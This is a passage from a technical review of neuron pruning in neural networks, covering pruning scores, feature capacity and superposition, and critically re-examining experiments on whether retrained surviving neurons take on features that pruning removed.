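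Suppose one neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 0.4 and its output weight is 3, while another's ranges from 0 to 1.2 and its output weight is 0.1. The first can change the next neuron's sum by 1.2 and the second by only 0.12, but the second may well have the higher magnitude score. The size of the inputs also matters, because a neuron that receives a distance in millimetres needs a weight a thousand times smaller than one that receives it in metres. Ye and colleagues point out that statisticians put variables on a common scale before using the size of regression coefficients to choose between them. Inside a network, a layer's inputs are the previous layer's activations, which can differ widely in size.

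He, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *Reshaping Deep Neural Network for Fast Decoding by Node-Pruning*, compared the magnitude score with the average absolute value of a neuron's output weights and with the entropy of its activity. The entropy is highest if the activation is above 0.5 for half of the training data and lowest if it is always above or always below 0.5. They tested the scores on a speech recogniser with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, ranking all the hidden neurons together.

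Without retraining, removing 1,000 of the 5,120 hidden neurons raised the share of wrongly recognised speech sounds from 20.79% to around 40%. After retraining, networks pruned using any of the three scores could match or even beat the original network. Scoring neurons by their output weights gave the best and most stable results, and random removal was generally worse than using any of the three scores. With the output-weight score, He and colleagues could remove 37.5% of the parameters without losing accuracy.

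This is weak evidence for preferring output weights. The error rates after retraining were all between about 20.4% and 21.6%, the test set had only 24 speakers, and He and colleagues don't report repeated runs. The experiment also suited the magnitude score, because the first hidden layer had 1,323 inputs and the others 1,024, so layer width hardly affected the ranking. The neurons used a sigmoid activation, which maps every sum to between 0 and 1, so the exact rescaling symmetry of ReLU doesn't apply either. In a ReLU network, rescaling that changes a neuron's input-weight score also changes its output-weight score in the opposite direction.

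He and colleagues then used output weights to prune a larger recogniser for telephone conversations, with seven hidden layers of 2,048 neurons. They removed 6,500 of the 14,336 hidden neurons using a global ranking, which left layers of 1,981, 1,604, 662, 164, 587, 1,071 and 1,767 neurons. The middle layer lost 92% of its neurons, but after retraining the word error rate was 25.6%, compared with 25.7% before pruning. The network may have needed few neurons in that layer, which shrank the most even though all the hidden layers started at the same width.

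Tianxing He's undergraduate thesis, *Structure Optimization of Deep Neural Network in Speech Recognition* (2014), reports an even narrower middle layer of 97 neurons and a word error rate of 25.5% after 7,000 neurons were removed. He also tried training a network with a narrow middle layer from the start. It did worse than the original, though the thesis gives no figures, and he suspected that bad starting values were the cause. If he was right, the surviving weights were useful in this case.

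Other scores combine several properties of a neuron. In *Node Pruning Based on Entropy of Weights and Node Activity*, Takeda, Nakadai and Komatani (2017) added the entropy of a neuron's weights to the entropy of its activity, because activity alone mainly identifies neurons whose output never changes.

### Scores for language models

*SPQ* (2026), a pruning method for language models, scores each neuron in the feed-forward layers by its average absolute or squared activation on sample text and removes the lowest-scoring neurons. It also prunes more from layers with lower average activation. The neuron score reflects the size of the inputs but not the output weights, and rescaling still changes it. A neuron with a large constant activation also gets a high score, even though the next layer's biases could replace it.

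*StructPrune* (2025) instead multiplies the norm of the weights by the norm of the inputs they act on. This extends Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the size of its input, to whole structures. When applied to a neuron's output weights, such a product solves the rescaling problem, because the activation grows by the same factor as the weights shrink. *StructPrune* uses the score mainly because it needs little extra computation.

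*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares Wanda with pruning by weight magnitude alone in three small language models. The researchers removed individual weights and didn't retrain the models. The table shows perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model | Weights removed | Before pruning | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
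| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 410 | 2,359 | 489 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 64.2 | 93.8 | 286 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 64.2 | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% | 64.2 | 4,472 | 9,315 |

Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda was consistently better, but their figures for Gemma 3 show the opposite up to 40% sparsity. Wanda's large advantage in the other two models may not come only from measuring the inputs, because the two methods also ranked weights differently. Magnitude pruning used one threshold for the whole network, whereas Wanda compared each weight only with others feeding the same neuron, so it couldn't prune one layer much more than another.

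Recent work doesn't seem to include a similar comparison for whole neurons in language models. It has mostly compared activity-based scores with random removal or learned selection. There is some reason to expect that input weights would do poorly. In the Llama and Gemma models, each feed-forward neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the result by the other. Multiplying the second sum's weights by c and dividing the neuron's output weights by c leaves the model unchanged, so the rescaling problem remains. It's also not obvious how to combine two sets of input weights into one score.

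## How the number of neurons affects the sharing of features

Deleting neurons by any rule can force features to share the remaining neurons, or it can eliminate some features altogether. In theory, the outcome depends on how important and how rare the features are. In most experiments that vary a layer's width, wider layers have less sharing, but networks of the same width can still differ a lot in how much their neurons mix features.

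### Feature capacity

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, by Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, calculates feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself, from the weights that connect each feature to the neurons. If W_i is the list of these weights for feature i, its capacity is

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. W_i·W_j measures how much the directions of features i and j overlap, and it is zero when they are at right angles.

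If two features share one neuron equally, with W_1 = W_2 = 1, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If each has its own neuron, with W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0, 1), their overlap is zero and both capacities are 1. If they share one neuron unequally, with weights of 2 and 1, their capacities are 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

The capacities of the features in a layer add up to at most the number of neurons, so pruning a neuron lowers the total capacity that the features can share.

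Capacity doesn't measure how mixed a single neuron is. Two features at right angles each have a capacity of 1, even if they are rotated so that each neuron responds to both. Shi and colleagues add that capacity describes only how the feature directions are arranged. The rest of the network may still read a high-capacity feature inaccurately or not use it.

### Sharing a neuron or losing a feature

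Scherlis and colleagues asked how a network should divide its capacity among features to minimize the loss. Extra capacity should go to whichever feature reduces the loss most, so at the best division, a little more capacity for any feature that shares dimensions would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets its own dimension if even its last bit of capacity reduces the loss by more than this, and gets no capacity if even its first bit would reduce the loss by less. Important features therefore have their own dimensions, less important ones share, and the network drops the least important.

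To get exact numbers, they studied a small network whose neurons square their weighted sums instead of applying ReLU. Its task is to compute Σ v_i·x_i², where x_i is the value of feature i and v_i is its importance. For independent features, the best capacity is

C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The number λ makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. The number k is the kurtosis, which is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. The formula applies when k is above 3. Otherwise sharing never pays, and the most important features get one neuron each until the neurons run out.

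If a feature is present with probability p and its values when present are uniformly distributed around zero, k = 1.8/p. Sharing can therefore be worthwhile only for features present less than 60% of the time. The table lists the capacities that the result gives for five features, in order of their importances (10, 4, 3, 2 and 1).

| Neurons | Each feature present in 20% of inputs (k = 9) | Every feature always present (k = 1.8) |
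|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0.78, 0.22 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0.56, 0.33, 0.11, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

When the features are rare, removing the fifth neuron makes the two least important features share a neuron. Removing the fourth makes the network drop the least important feature, and the third feature starts sharing. When the features are always present, the network loses exactly one feature with each neuron, and the remaining features never share. The same amount of pruning can therefore increase overlap in one network and only remove features in another. Plettscher's experiments on artificial data test the prediction that overlap increases.

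These figures describe the best possible network, and retraining a pruned network may not reach it. How features share dimensions also depends on the activation function. In the squaring network, all the features that share form one large group spread over many neurons, so removing a neuron disturbs each of them a little. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, features often share in small sets, such as two features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. If that dimension lines up with a neuron, deleting the neuron removes both features without affecting the others. When Scherlis and colleagues tested networks of this kind with six features in three dimensions, even a feature far more important than the others could share dimensions with them.

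### The same weights on more neurons

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, did roughly the reverse of neuron pruning. They spread a trained network's weights over more neurons without increasing the number of non-zero weights. To do this, they replaced each neuron with α new ones and divided its input weights among them. For α = 2, a neuron with input weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 might become one neuron with 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0 and another with 0, 0, 0.7 and 0.6. Both get a copy of the old bias and output weights. Copying the output weights adds non-zero weights, so the researchers also set the smallest weights in the network to zero. They then continued training with all the zeros fixed, and gave the original network the same amount of extra training for comparison.

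The main test uses a logical task whose features are known. In the basic case, the input has 32 true-or-false variables grouped into eight clauses of four, and each clause counts as a feature. The correct answer is yes if all four variables in at least one clause are true. The answer is yes for half of the examples, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The original network had eight neurons, each connected to all 32 variables, for a total of 256 input weights. Splitting each neuron in two gave 16 neurons with 16 inputs each. Kong and colleagues divided the inputs either by clause, keeping the four variables of a clause together, or at random. Accuracy was 78.7% for the original network, 99.4% after splitting by clause and 88.7% after splitting at random. These figures come from a single illustrative example with 1,000 passes through the data before the split and 1,000 after it. In most of their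 other experiments, each phase lasted 25 passes.

They attribute the original network's lower accuracy to clauses sharing neurons. The table gives the total capacity of all clauses, averaged over five runs, for different numbers of clauses. Every original network had eight neurons.

| Clauses | Original network | Split by clause | Split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| 6 | 2.91 | 5.48 | 5.27 |
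| 8 | 3.94 | 6.98 | 6.85 |
| 15 | 5.58 | 10.79 | 10.90 |
| 32 | 7.70 | 16.87 | 13.80 |

With eight clauses, the average capacity per clause rose from 0.49, about the same as for two features sharing a neuron equally, to 0.87. Some of this increase comes before any retraining, because two clauses that share a neuron no longer overlap there if the split sends them to different new neurons. Capacity doesn't explain why splitting by clause gave much higher accuracy than splitting at random, since both led to nearly the same capacity.

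### Sharing without a shortage

With three clauses and eight neurons, the original networks had more than twice as many neurons as features, but the clauses still reached only 1.90 of a possible 3. Eight neurons are also enough to solve the eight-clause task perfectly, with one neuron per clause. Kong and colleagues gave true variables values between 3 and 3.5 and false ones values between 0 and 0.5. A neuron with a weight of 1 on each of the four variables in its clause, zero on all others and a bias of −11 fires only when its clause is satisfied, because four true variables add up to at least 12, while three true ones and a false one add up to at most 11. Training didn't produce this solution in the original network.

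*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation for why features share neurons even when neurons are plentiful. The random initial weights may link two features most strongly to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both links. If each of eight features starts out most strongly linked to one of eight neurons at random, the expected number of feature pairs that share a neuron is 28/8 = 3.5, and doubling the number of neurons only halves that number.

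Training a pruned network from new random weights would again assign features to neurons by chance. With fewer neurons available, more features would probably share a neuron by accident. Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights, so it wouldn't repeat this assignment.

### Why random splits help

Kong and colleagues also estimated how much splitting reduces the opportunities for sharing. They count a collision when one neuron is connected to every variable in two different clauses. In the original network, every neuron is connected to every variable, so each of the 28 pairs of clauses collides in each of the eight neurons, for a total of 224 collisions.

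Now suppose there are α times as many neurons, each connected to a random fraction 1/α of the variables. Two clauses of k variables each have 2k variables in total, and the chance that one neuron is connected to all of them is about α^−2k. Multiplying by the larger number of neurons changes the expected number of collisions by a factor of

α · α^−2k = α^−(2k−1)

With α = 2 and k = 4, this is 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. The approximation assumes many variables. With only 32, an exact count gives about 1/409, so the number of collisions falls from 224 to an expected 0.55.

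Random splitting also has a drawback, because a neuron can't detect a clause alone unless it is connected to all four of the clause's variables. In the analysis, every clause will probably have such a neuron, but only if the original network is wide enough. For two-way splits and eight clauses, guaranteeing a 95% chance of this takes about 41 original neurons. With eight original neurons, each clause has a 44% chance of having no suitable neuron under the same model. This may be why random splitting did worse than splitting by clause in the example, although several neurons can still detect a clause together.

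### Image classifiers

Kong and colleagues applied the procedure to small image classifiers that take their input from CLIP, an OpenAI network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, averaged over ten runs. The middle column is a control with as many neurons and non-zero weights as the split network. The inputs to each of its new neurons are chosen independently, so neurons can share inputs and some inputs can go unused.

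| Original neurons | Original network | Overlapping inputs | Random split, separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

Splitting helped a lot in very narrow layers but hardly at all in wide ones. Other image sets showed the same pattern. On FashionMNIST, which has ten classes of clothing, random splitting raised accuracy from 63.5% to 79.8% when the layer had three neurons before splitting, but only from 85.2% to 86.1% when it had ten. In a five-layer classifier for the thousand ImageNet classes, splitting raised accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

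Kong and colleagues use the control to argue that width alone isn't enough and that separating the inputs matters. This argument fits the results for 32 neurons or more, where the control did slightly worse than the original network. In the narrowest layers, the control achieved most or all of the gain, so separating the inputs can't be the main reason for the gain there.

Some original networks also failed to learn. When Kong and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a four-neuron classifier together on CIFAR-100, the original network stayed at 1% accuracy, which is chance level. In one version, splitting neurons at random raised this to 27%. A gain like this may come mainly from making training work. The image experiments also provide only indirect evidence about mixing. Because the real features are unknown, Kong and colleagues measured the similarity of the neurons' weights,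 which fell after splitting. Again, part of this drop is automatic, because new neurons split from the same old one share no inputs.

### Why pruning isn't the exact reverse

Pruning neurons does not necessarily increase sharing, even though adding them reduced it, because the reverse of splitting neurons is merging them. Merging the 16 neurons in the logical task back into eight would keep all 256 input weights, whereas pruning eight of the 16 leaves only 128. Pruning can therefore delete a clause entirely, and sharing increases only if retraining rebuilds that clause on a neuron that already detects another.

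Splitting also adds neurons and gives each one fewer inputs, and either change could reduce sharing. Neuron pruning reduces the number of neurons but leaves each remaining neuron in the layer with all its inputs. A remaining neuron can therefore learn a lost feature during retraining, whereas a neuron with some input weights fixed at zero can do so only if it still has the right connections. Experiments that prune similar logical networks by magnitude are closer to neuron pruning than splitting is.

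The starting width also matters. Without splitting, the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy was 25 points lower with four neurons than with eight, but only 0.6 points lower with 64 than with 128. Each network learned from random starting weights rather than being pruned from a wider one, but the results suggest that a wide layer could lose half its neurons with little need for the rest to share features.

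### Equal size, different mixing

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compared networks of the same size that solve the same task equally well. A fixed random projection compressed 512 features into 64 numbers, from which the network had to recover the features. Each feature was present in one input out of 64, so about eight were present at a time. In most experiments the network had 1,024 hidden neurons, twice the number of features.

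To measure mixing, they turned on one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. They called a neuron monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss, but those trained with higher rates had far more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were almost monosemantic.

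The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the mixed ones had positive biases. A negative bias stops a neuron from firing unless its input is strong enough, which filters out weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1. At first no neuron fired, so training couldn't adjust the weights. They added a small penalty that slowly moved the biases back towards zero until neurons began to fire, and switched it off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with a similar loss.

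Even these networks kept a group of mixed neurons. With 64 inputs, exactly 65 neurons had positive biases, and most of them fired for many features. There were 33 such neurons with 32 inputs and 130 with 128 inputs, so their number followed the size of the input rather than a shortage of neurons. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together compute a linear function that adjusts the network's confidence in its output.

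When Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of neurons, wider networks had more monosemantic neurons, but the proportion peaked at one neuron per feature. With a negative starting bias, many neurons were monosemantic even when the network had fewer neurons than features. The negative bias increased the loss slightly at 256, 384 and 512 neurons, but above 512 the more monosemantic networks had lower loss. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that mixing features within neurons compensates for having too few neurons for the task.

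The result was different when the network had to calculate the absolute values of differences between features. On this task, less mixed networks had lower losses. Producing them reliably required a negative starting bias and either a weak penalty on the biases or a high learning rate.

Pruning may therefore change mixing even when accuracy stays the same. If a pruned network is retrained with a different learning rate from the original, it may also be hard to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of pruning. The risk may be smaller with fine-tuning, since Jermyn and colleagues saw these differences in networks trained from random weights. They weakly believe that training can't move gradually from one kind of solution to the other without raising the loss. If so, a lightly pruned network would probably keep the kind of solution it started with.

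The magnitude score also leaves out the bias, which is the clearest sign of a monosemantic neuron in these networks. A third group of neurons, between the monosemantic and the mixed ones, had small weights, biases close to zero and little effect on the output. A rule that removes small weights would probably delete many of these neurons first and have little effect on the other two groups.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation wide layers need by removing connections at random before training. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that ordinary layers did better for the same computation. This seems to conflict with the benefits of splitting, but Kong and colleagues removed connections only after a first round of training, and their largest gains were in layers of fewer than ten neurons.

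### Language models with few connections

In November 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, described small language models trained on Python code with most of their weights at zero. After every training step, the researchers pruned weights by magnitude, keeping only the largest in each matrix and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. They also allowed only about one activation in four to be non-zero, so the results don't come from sparse weights alone.

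The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a simple task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They called this part a circuit. To find it, they trained a mask that removed neurons and other components by fixing their activations at their average values. Across 20 tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections.

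Small circuits suggest that the model keeps its tasks separate, but their size doesn't directly measure how many features each neuron responds to. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) also presents evidence that the search for circuits can find ones that weren't really present in the original model. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, which shows that the circuit's components matter but not that they work the same way when isolated.

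Gao and colleagues also changed the width while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. Wider models had both a lower loss and smaller circuits, which agrees with the splitting experiments. But each neuron again had fewer connections as the number of neurons grew, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra neurons from that of fewer connections per neuron. Making a model sparser without changing its width also gave smaller circuits, but a higher loss.

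These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they still contain mixed neurons. Only some neurons in the circuits responded to a single thing across the whole training data. In the more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful even in a sparse network, or that their models, with layers thousands of neurons wide, were still too narrow.

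## What retraining does to the surviving neurons

Retraining can make a surviving neuron respond to a feature that pruning removed. A model with two features shows when this lowers the loss.

### Two features, one neuron left

Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A network has to reproduce both, and it has one linear neuron (a neuron without an activation function) for each. We delete the first neuron. The survivor has input weights (a, 1), so its activation is h = a·x₁ + x₂. With output weights (b, 1), the network's estimates are b·h for x₁ and h for x₂. Half the average squared error is

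L = ½[(1 − ab)² + b² + a²] = ½[1 + (a − b)² + a²b²]

Just after pruning, a and b are both zero and the loss is ½, all of it from the missing feature. The other two terms can't be negative, so no other values of a and b give a lower loss. With a = b = 0.5, for example, the loss is 0.53. The network recovers a quarter of x₁, but each feature now adds error to the estimate of the other.

This formula fixes the survivor's weights for its own feature at 1. If those weights can change too, a neuron that mixes the two features can match the loss of one that encodes only its own feature, but can't improve on it. For example, input and output weights of (0.6, 0.8) give a loss of exactly ½, because the network then retains only one mixture of the two features. Whether retraining produces a mixed neuron therefore depends on the starting weights.

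Suppose the second neuron had input weights (0.3, 1) before pruning, and the first neuron cancelled the unwanted 0.3 through an output weight of −0.3. Pruning the first neuron removes this correction and raises the loss to 0.545. Retraining with small gradient steps then brings both the input and the output weights of the second neuron to about (0.15, 1). The neuron now responds less to the lost feature, but the network uses that response to estimate the feature. If the second neuron's input and output weights for the lost feature both start at zero, the slope of the loss is zero for both, and retraining changes neither.

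The outcome is different if the lost feature matters more. If errors on x₁ count four times as much as errors on x₂, the best solution is to drop x₂ and use the neuron for x₁ alone. The neuron's weights rotate gradually from x₂ to x₁, so it encodes a mix of the two during retraining and only x₁ at the end.

Mixtures of correlated features last longer. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with room for only one of two correlated features stores their sum. With a correlation of 0.5, storing the sum reduces the loss in the model above from 0.5 to 0.25. It is debatable whether such a neuron counts as polysemantic, since the two features are related.

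Unrelated features can share a neuron usefully if they are often absent and an activation function cleans up the outputs. Say each feature is present independently in a fraction p of inputs, always with the value 1, and each output passes through ReLU. The survivor can then use the +1 and −1 code that Shi and colleagues describe, which fails only when both features are present. Elhage and colleagues compared this solution with dropping either feature. In this simplified case, if errors on the lost feature count v times as much as errors on the other, the average squared errors are:

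| What the survivor encodes | Error | Error when p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own feature | v·p(1 − p) | 0.09v |
| Only the lost feature | p(1 − p) | 0.09 |
| Both, with opposite signs | (1 + v)p² | 0.01(1 + v) |

When each feature is present in 10% of inputs, sharing is best if v is between ⅛ and 8. At 30%, the range shrinks to between 0.75 and 1.33, and above a third, sharing is never best. Features that never occur together can share without any loss. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks tend to give such features opposite directions.

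ReLU matters here because it turns a wrongly negative output into a correct zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) likewise calls it essential for suppressing small interference between overlapping features. When there are more features, some can overlap while others disappear. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls this partial representation.

Retraining may miss the best of these solutions. A pruned network starts from an arrangement of features that suited a wider layer, and Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving between arrangements.

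### Removing the neurons for location names

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez tested whether surviving neurons take over a lost concept. They fine-tuned three pretrained language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Then they zeroed the weights of the 50% of neurons most strongly linked to location names and retrained each model for eight epochs.

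To find neurons sensitive to locations, the researchers compared each neuron's average activation on words labelled as locations with its average on other words. They ranked the neurons by the absolute difference and gave each block of 100 the same saliency score, from 1 for the top block down towards 0. Saliency is therefore a rank within the model, not an absolute measure of how strongly a neuron responds.

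Lo and colleagues also measured how much each neuron's preferred words changed. They took the five words that activated a neuron most before pruning and the five that did so after retraining, converted them into Word2Vec vectors (lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts), and averaged each set of five. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers treated scores above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

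The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Each score covers all types of names and is the average of three runs.

| Model and neurons removed | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, linked to locations | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, linked to locations | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
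| DistilGPT2, chosen at random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Pruning almost completely removed DistilBERT's ability to find names, but the model regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. In one run that scored only location names, F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then recovered to 0.955. The score for all names fell just as far, so pruning didn't selectively remove the ability to find locations.

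DistilGPT2 did worse after random pruning than after losing the neurons that supposedly mattered most. Lo and colleagues write that this is expected because random neurons probably don't encode the concepts the task needs, but if so, removing them should do less harm than removing the neurons that matter most.

DistilGPT2's final score of 0.507 is higher than before pruning, but this may only be due to more training. The models had three epochs of fine-tuning before pruning and eight after, and Lo and colleagues don't report an unpruned model with the same extra training. Recovery alone is also weak evidence about what individual neurons encode, since the image classifiers that Mittal and colleagues pruned at random recovered too.

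Lo and colleagues say their GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, but their results list only an input layer and 12 further layers. According to the website Brain Drip, the smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and the 1.5-billion-parameter version has 48. They almost certainly used the smallest, which has 124 million parameters, so all three models in the experiment are small.

### Did locations move to earlier layers?

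Lo and colleagues conclude that retraining moved the lost concept from later layers to earlier ones. In DistilBERT, the last layer held 22% of the location neurons (those with a saliency above 0.5) before pruning and 9% after retraining. Layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20%.

Much of this shift follows from the choice of neurons to remove. The pruned half of the model was the half with saliency above 0.5, so the last layer lost about 594 of its 768 neurons and had few left to relearn anything. The third column of this table is a calculation from the second:

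| DistilBERT layer | Share of location neurons before pruning | Share of all surviving neurons | Share of location neurons after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 12.3% | 16.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 18.2% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 15.1% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |

After retraining, the last three layers had 31% of the surviving neurons but 45% of the location neurons, so location neurons were still concentrated in the later layers.

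For DistilGPT2, Lo and colleagues report that the last layer's share of location neurons fell from 25.8% to 7.8%, but the "before" and "after" columns of their table seem to be swapped. In their table for random pruning, the last layer of the unpruned model has only 7.0%. The percentages also match whole numbers of neurons out of 1,300 before pruning and 2,700 after, although a model should have about twice as many location neurons before half of it is removed. The random-pruning table has 2,700 before and 1,300 after. If the columns are swapped back, the last layer's share rises from 7.8% to 25.8%, which is the opposite of a move to earlier layers. In GPT-2, the last layer's share also rose, from 0.8% to 11.2%, while the shares of layers 5 to 11 fell.

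Exchanging the columns could also explain why random pruning hurt DistilGPT2 more. Targeted pruning would have removed about 27% of its last layer, compared with around 50% for random pruning and 77% for targeted pruning in DistilBERT. F1 fell by 11%, 51% and 96% respectively. The immediate damage may have depended mostly on how much of the last layer was left, since the part of the model that labels the names reads from that layer.

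Lo and colleagues also found that average saliency rose in the middle layers. But removing the top half of a ranking moves the remaining neurons up. If the deleted neurons stay in the ranking with no activity, every active survivor scores above 0.5 even if it has learned nothing. In a random sample from the retrained DistilBERT, four neurons in layer 1 responded most to "deepest", "scary", "Half" and "tests", yet the reported saliency for that layer was 0.649.

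### Are the survivors more mixed?

The main example of a neuron that became mixed is number 4148, in layer 5 of DistilBERT. These are the words that activated it most:

| Stage | Top five words |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian |
| After 2 epochs | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus |
| After 8 epochs | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic |

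Lo and colleagues read this as a blend of the neuron's old concept, which included "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and the new one. The neuron clearly came to respond to words about places. But its original five words have no obvious common theme, while four of the final five describe where something comes from, so the neuron could just as well have become less mixed. "Egyptian" also suggests that the neuron already overlapped with the lost concept. In the two-feature model, that overlap lets a surviving neuron start relearning the concept.

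Other examples look more like replacement. Within two epochs, neuron 4983's top words changed from surnames such as Wilcox, Navarro and Peterson to Straits, Town, Congo, Delhi and Hague. Lo and colleagues list the top words of the five most salient neurons at that stage, and none of these neurons kept any of its original words. The neurons may still have responded to their old words, but too weakly for those words to appear among the top five.

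For a wider test, Lo and colleagues use the similarity score. In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency after retraining also tended to have high similarity, which suggests that related neurons took over the lost concept. That would fit the two-feature model, but it isn't evidence of mixing, because a neuron that never changes has a similarity of 1 whether it encodes one concept or ten. A neuron that switches from surnames to place names could also have a high similarity score because both are names.

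By contrast, in a second experiment that removed the neurons for person names, mean similarity after eight epochs was 0.93 in the input layer but only 0.11 in layer 5 and 0.04 in layer 6, the two layers where person names were most salient. These low averages don't fit the claim that the neurons that relearned the concept kept their old concepts, or a plot in the same paper that shows high similarity for most of the neurons with high saliency.

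Some apparent mixing may also come from ambiguous words. Lo and colleagues note that layers 3 and 4 of the retrained model responded to words like "Quincy", which can be a city or a person. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of mixing can confuse a neuron that responds to several concepts with one that responds to a single word with several meanings. A neuron that responds only to the word "Quincy" would seem to cover two concepts.

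A more basic problem is what Lo and colleagues count as a neuron. Their numbering fits seven sets of 768 units, and 768 is the size of the vectors that pass between DistilBERT's layers. The neurons inside its feed-forward blocks are far more numerous and, unlike these units, have an activation function. Elhage and colleagues see no reason to expect features to line up with individual units in the vectors between layers, because nothing in the architecture makes those directions special. Many of these units would probably look mixed in any transformer, pruned or not.

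The experiment by Lo and colleagues is also a poor model of magnitude pruning because it removed every neuron strongly linked to one concept, so only weakly linked neurons could relearn it. Pruning by the size of input weights would probably leave some of the concept's main neurons in place, so retraining would put less pressure on the other survivors to encode it.

Lo and colleagues warn against drawing definite links between saliency and similarity, because both varied widely, and say they couldn't check many neurons individually. In their preprint, they say the findings demonstrate "polysemantic capacities", but they changed the verb to "suggests" in the version published in August 2024.

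### Do survivors keep their old roles?

Later experiments suggest that retraining often leaves much about the surviving neurons unchanged. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) describes pruning a network for modelling atoms from 256 channels to 128. The researchers scored each channel's importance from its activations and gradients, right after pruning and again after retraining. The two rankings of the 128 survivors had a correlation of 0.81, and 14 of the top 16 channels were the same. A channel can stay important while the features it encodes change, so this is better evidence that the channels' roles were stable than that their features were. But it makes a complete reshuffling unlikely, at least in that network.

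*Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for weight pruning in an older type of network that learns the statistics of its data. Retraining after the smallest weights were removed didn't erase the effects of the first round of training. The pruned networks also performed worse than networks trained from the start with the same connections missing, so the weights kept from the first round hurt their performance.

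How well a feature survives may depend on how strongly the network represents it. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), networks learned several tasks in sequence, without pruning. Overlap made features vulnerable when they were new and weak, but strong features kept their directions even when they shared space with other features. If retraining after pruning works the same way, it should be hard for a lost feature to displace a surviving neuron's strong feature, and easier for it to displace a weak one.

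*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that a language model damaged by training on corrupted data relearned its original mechanism, in the same attention heads, after three epochs on clean data. That model still had all its original parts, whereas pruning deletes neurons, so any full recovery after pruning has to use other parts of the network.

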